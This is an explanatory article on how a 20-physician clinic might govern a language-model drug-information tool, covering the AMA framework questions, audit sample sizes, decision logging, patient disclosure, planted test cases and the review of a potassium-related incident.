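The AMA's governance framework of 13 October 2026 consists of four questions about any AI that performs a clinical function. The AMA wrote it for agentic AI, software that carries out tasks with some independence, and nobody has to follow it. Its premise, which Kallur quotes, is that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence", and that applies to simpler tools as well. Suppose a clinic with 20 physicians wants to use a language model that answers drug questions from guidelines and prescribing references. Its answers might read like this:

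| The AMA's question | What the clinic writes down |
|---|---|
| **Function:** what clinical function does the AI perform? | It answers physicians' questions about doses, interactions and side effects in adults. Physicians don't use it for pregnancy or chemotherapy. It can't see patients' records. |
| **Evidence and risk:** what shows that it can do this, and what happens if it fails? | A pharmacist checked its answers to 300 of the clinic's own past questions and found no harmful error. The worst likely failures are a dangerous dose and a missed interaction. |
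| **Authority and oversight:** what may it do, and under what conditions? | It may recommend but can't place orders. For blood thinners, insulin and opioids, the physician writes her own answer first and opens the cited source. If she and the tool still disagree, she calls the pharmacist. |
| **Accountability:** who is responsible for its risks and outcomes? | The physician is responsible for the prescription and for knowing the patient. The pharmacist runs the audits. The medical director can switch the tool off. The developer must announce each update and correct reported errors. |

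The clinic excludes pregnancy because hardly any of its 300 past questions were about pregnant women, so it doesn't know how well the tool answers such questions. If a later audit covers enough of them, the clinic can drop the exclusion. For this reason, the AMA recommends revisiting the evidence and the tool's authority often.

Unless the pharmacist also has paid hours for the audits, naming her does little more than settle whom to blame. In *AI Safety in Health Systems*, a Duke University white paper, Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026) write that it is often unclear who is accountable for individual tools. They advise keeping the people who run a tool separate from those who oversee it. A small clinic can at least choose an auditor who had no part in buying the tool.

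The clinic should also decide in advance which results would stop it from using the tool, because people who set the threshold after seeing the results will be tempted to set it where the tool passes. *AI Governance*, from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, calls for explicit go/no-go thresholds. For example, the clinic might start only if the 300 answers contain no harmful errors. If a harmful error occurs later, the clinic might suspend the tool for that whole class of drugs until someone has found the cause.

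A certificate can't replace this work. In 2026 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, launched a voluntary certification for responsible use of AI. It covers a hospital's governance, monitoring and training but doesn't validate any product, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*, so a certified hospital could still have a poor drug tool. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group, released playbooks on 27 May that fed into the certification, according to its *Governance Playbook Spotlight* (2026). *AI Governance in Health Care*, by the law firm Baker Donelson, notes that the playbooks' baseline controls vary with the size of the organisation, which should help a clinic of 20. It adds that US agencies and courts increasingly cite a voluntary federal framework for managing AI risks as evidence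 of responsible use. Written rules may therefore help a clinic in court, though they will hurt a clinic that ignored them.

### What to record

For each answer that affects a patient's care, the clinic should keep:

- the question exactly as the physician typed it
- the model version, the time, and the answer as it appeared on her screen
- the sources the tool cited, and which of them she opened
- her own view before she saw the answer, if she had one
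- what she decided, and why she agreed or disagreed

Software can record the first three items. Black Book Market Research's *Healthcare AI Governance Readiness & Hidden Work Benchmark 2026 Report* recommends logging much the same things for high-risk tools, along with whether the user accepted, modified or rejected the output. The physician has to write the rest, but it can be short. For example, if the tool suggests the antibiotic co-trimoxazole for a woman with a bladder infection, the note might read: "Own view: nitrofurantoin. Tool: co-trimoxazole. Rejected because she takes spironolactone and both drugs raise potassium."

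If a physician asks 12 questions a day and four of the answers affect care, writing a 45-second note for each of those four takes three minutes a day. Over 220 working days that is 11 hours, or 220 hours for all 20 physicians. Writing a note for every question would triple the time. These figures are guesses, and Black Book sensibly suggests measuring the extra minutes early. The clinic could also ask for a written reason only when the drug is high-risk or the physician and the tool disagree.

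Silverboard, the lawyer Shryock interviewed, advises physicians to record whether they used AI, whether they followed it and why, and to note any advice they rejected. In a dispute, such a record can establish what the tool recommended and whether the physician had reached her own view first. It can't prove that she read the source, although a log showing that she opened a 40-page guideline for two seconds would suggest that she didn't. It also can't prove that her decision was reasonable, which experts would still have to judge. A note written after the patient came to harm is much weaker evidence, so the software should record the time of each entry and keep earlier versions. The clinic should keep the log for at least as long as patients can sue, and protect it like any other patient record.

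JD Supra reports that the Federation of State Medical Boards wants scrutiny to increase as a tool comes closer to practising medicine, with administrative tasks at the low end and clinical decision support at the high end. A drug tool is near the high end. Under the North Carolina Medical Board's (2018) statement on documentation, amended in January 2026, physicians are responsible for the accuracy of notes transcribed with AI. Such statements don't create new standards, but the board's staff use them in investigations and prosecutions (North Carolina Medical Board, 2026). According to Silverboard, a Texas statute also requires providers who record visits with AI to verify the result.

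### Telling patients

Australia has one of the clearer rules. Since August 2024, its national regulator has expected health practitioners to tell patients about their use of AI, and to involve patients in the decision to use a tool that needs their personal data, Mondaq reports.

In the United States, whether patients must be told about AI use depends on the state. California requires a disclaimer on clinical messages that generative AI writes to patients, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed them. Texas requires practitioners to tell patients when they use AI for diagnosis, including treatment recommendations based on the patient's record. National guidance is vaguer. Joint Commission and CHAI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* (2025) advises notifying patients "when appropriate" if AI directly affects their care, and obtaining consent "where and when relevant".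 *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) objects that those words leave the hard questions open. Physicians don't ask permission to use one scalpel instead of another, for example, and it is unclear whether every radiology report would need a disclaimer.

Where the law leaves a choice, the clinic could decide how to tell patients about the tool based on what information it received and what its answer changed. A physician who asks for the usual dose of a drug, without mentioning a patient, is using the tool much like a textbook. A line in the clinic's privacy notice, one of the options Silverboard mentions, seems enough for that. If she enters the patient's details or changes the treatment because of the answer, she should tell the patient directly: "I checked your tablets with an AI tool, and it pointed out a problem that the guideline confirms." She should always ask before recording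 a visit. Sharp HealthCare in San Diego faces a class action from a patient who alleges that its clinicians recorded consultations with an AI tool without notice or consent.

Silverboard puts patients' comfort with AI at about 50-50, so some will refuse its use. The physician can then look the drug up in an ordinary reference. Telling a patient about the tool doesn't reduce anyone's duty to check, because a patient who agrees to its use has not agreed to careless prescribing.

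### Chatbots nobody approved

Rules for the drug tool do little good if physicians take their harder questions to a chatbot on their own phones. Joyce and colleagues recommend a searchable inventory of every clinical AI tool in the organisation, listing each tool's purpose, intended users and the person accountable for it. Compiling it will reveal software that a department bought without telling anyone, but not the chatbots physicians use on their personal phones.

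A total ban would probably make the problem harder to see, since health workers say they use unapproved tools mainly for speed, or because no approved tool does the job. It is better to write down what they may and may not do. Becker's Hospital Review's *AMA issues AI guidance for health systems* reports that the AMA's 2025 toolkit recommends this, and Fierce Healthcare's *AMA releases AI governance toolkit for health systems* reports that the toolkit includes example policies. A workable rule might allow general questions but forbid anything that could identify a patient, even without a name, such as a rare diagnosis combined with an age and a town. The physician would also have to confirm the answer in an approved source before acting on it, and record it like any other. Staff could then be surveyed anonymously every few months about what they still use the chatbot for, which would show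 where the approved tool falls short.

Physicians remain responsible even if someone else chose the tool. The New Mexico Medical Board's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2024) sets out the board's expectations of physicians "regardless of who introduces AI into the practice". Clinics in England have less freedom over note-taking tools because, according to Mondaq, NHS England's guidance of June 2025 requires tools that summarise consultations to have approval from the medicines and devices regulator.

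### How many answers to audit

Suppose the pharmacist checks 300 randomly chosen answers and finds no harmful error. The true rate could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance that all 300 are harmless is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that leaves at least a 5% chance of this is the 95% upper bound:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

The true rate is therefore probably below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of clean answers is a shortcut that gives nearly the same result. One harmful error among the 300 answers would raise that upper bound to about 1.6%.

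The 20 physicians each ask 12 questions a day, or 52,800 a year in total, so an error rate of 1% would still mean 528 harmful answers a year. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 answers with no harmful errors. The calculation also assumes that the pharmacist notices every harmful error. If she catches only 60% of them, the bound rises to about 1.7%. If only 15 of the 300 answers are about blood thinners, the error rate on that topic could be as high as 18% even if she finds no harmful errors in those 15, so she should check extra answers about the most dangerous drugs.

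An update to the model can make the whole audit out of date. Joint Commission and CHAI say that a change to the model may call for an unplanned check, and that tools which inform clinical decisions need checking more often than administrative ones. In June 2026 the AMA called for a full audit each year, plus audits after significant changes to the model, its training data or clinical guidelines. The AMA was writing about insurers' tools, but its schedule also suits the clinic's. Reviewing 300 answers at four minutes each takes 20 hours, which is too much to repeat for a monthly update. The clinic could rerun 50 difficult questions with known answers after each update and keep the full sample for the yearly review and major changes.

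It takes much more work to measure how well physicians catch the errors. Suppose their rate of resisting incorrect advice is near 65%, as in the CORA study, and the clinic wants to know it to within 10 percentage points. The number of cases it needs is

1.96² × 0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 0.10² ≈ 87

The 1.96 comes from the usual 95% margin of error. Only cases in which the physician was right at first and the tool was wrong count towards the 87. The CORA study had 48 such cases in 736 decisions, so a clinic with the same mix would need about 1,340 decisions to reach 87. If the physician's first answer and finding out who was right take seven minutes per decision, the total is about 156 hours.

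A better tool makes this harder because fewer decisions are informative. If only one in 100 is, the clinic needs about 8,700 decisions to get 87 informative cases. It will need more than 87 if physicians differ widely, because it can't learn much about other physicians from ten decisions by one who accepts everything. The rate of accepting correct advice takes fewer decisions to measure. The CORA study had 171 informative cases for that rate, so about 375 decisions would be enough.

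### Planted test cases

The clinic can avoid most of this work by writing the cases itself. Physicians answer questions about invented patients, then see a prepared reply from the tool that is sometimes wrong. If their first answers are right 80% of the time, 109 cases with wrong advice should produce the 87 needed. If a third of all the test cases contain an error, the clinic needs 327 cases, or about 16 a year for each physician. At four minutes a case, each physician spends just over an hour a year on them.

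Joint Commission and CHAI suggest comparing a tool's outputs with known parameters, but that tests only the tool. Planted cases test the physician and the tool together. They also involve showing physicians false medical advice, so they need safeguards:

- The patients are invented, and the cases run in a separate copy of the software that can't send an order to a pharmacy.
- A pharmacist and a physician both confirm that the planted advice is wrong and that the information on the screen is enough to show it.
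- The physician sees the right answer as soon as she finishes the case, so that she doesn't remember a false dose.
- Physicians know that the clinic runs these tests and have agreed how it will use the results. Managers see only group results, and each physician sees her own.
- Staff keep the planted answers out of the tool's document collection and its error statistics.

Where possible, the planted errors should be ones the tool has really made, since invented errors may be easier or harder to spot. The clinic should also get legal advice on who could obtain the results. If physicians missed a third of the planted errors and the clinic did nothing about it, a patient's lawyer could use that against the clinic.

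Physicians will probably do better on these cases than in real practice, because they know the case is a test and soon learn that errors are common. Making errors rarer would help, but if only one case in ten contained one, the clinic would need 1,090 cases. Airports avoid this problem by projecting fictional weapons onto X-ray images of real luggage and telling the screener immediately afterwards. A clinic shouldn't do the same, because a physician who is called away before the correction appears might act on false advice about a real patient. Planted cases are therefore most useful for comparisons, such as testing whether physicians resist more bad advice after training or with a new screen layout.

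### Reviewing one incident

A physician at the clinic asks the tool for a dose of co-trimoxazole for a 78-year-old woman who takes spironolactone for heart failure. The physician prescribes the dose the tool gives. Five days later the woman is in hospital with a dangerously high potassium level.

The clinic could easily miss the tool's part in an incident. Joyce and colleagues point out that patients usually can't see AI tools, so their reports may not mention them, and that staff may attribute the incident to something else. Some health systems send any safety report that might involve AI to a specialist reviewer. A box for AI on the existing incident form makes this easier, and staff should tick it for near misses too.

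Before looking for causes, the clinic saves the log and searches it for other patients whose physicians received similar advice. It also needs a plan for pausing the tool, at least for questions about drugs that raise potassium. The Joint Commission and CHAI advise telling the developer. Where appropriate, they also advise sharing the details, without names, through a patient safety organisation, which collects such reports from many hospitals.

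The reviewers then put the same question to the same version of the model 50 times. Suppose 46 of the replies include a warning about potassium, as did the original reply in the log. The four omissions are a fault that the developer should fix, but they didn't cause this injury. If the original reply had left the warning out, the reviewers would check whether the documents the model searched described the interaction, so they could decide whether to correct the collection or the model.

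The warning was in the last paragraph, and the physician had to click "show more" to see it. To test the interface, the reviewers show the same screen to ten colleagues who haven't heard about the case and give them plenty of time, and six would prescribe the drug. Ten others see the warning at the top of the reply, and only one would prescribe it. Twenty people are too few to settle the matter, but moving a warning takes little work, so the result is reason enough to do it.

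The physician saw 31 patients that day instead of her usual 22, and spent nine seconds on the reply. The workload may be the reason, but the reviewers need to compare that day with her quieter ones to find out. If she normally opens the full reply and skips it only when the clinic is overbooked, the clinic should change the schedule. If she rarely opens it on any day, the extra patients probably made little difference.

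The reviewers consider the physician last, to guard against hindsight. They ask what a competent colleague would have done with the same screen and the same amount of time. Four of the ten colleagues avoided the error, so it was avoidable, but the other six made it too. She and those six may need to learn about this interaction. The reviewers would judge her differently if nearly all of her colleagues had caught the error, or if she had broken a rule that the others followed. But the clinic's rule about opening the source covered only blood thinners, insulin and opioids, so the clinic adds drugs that raise potassium to the list.
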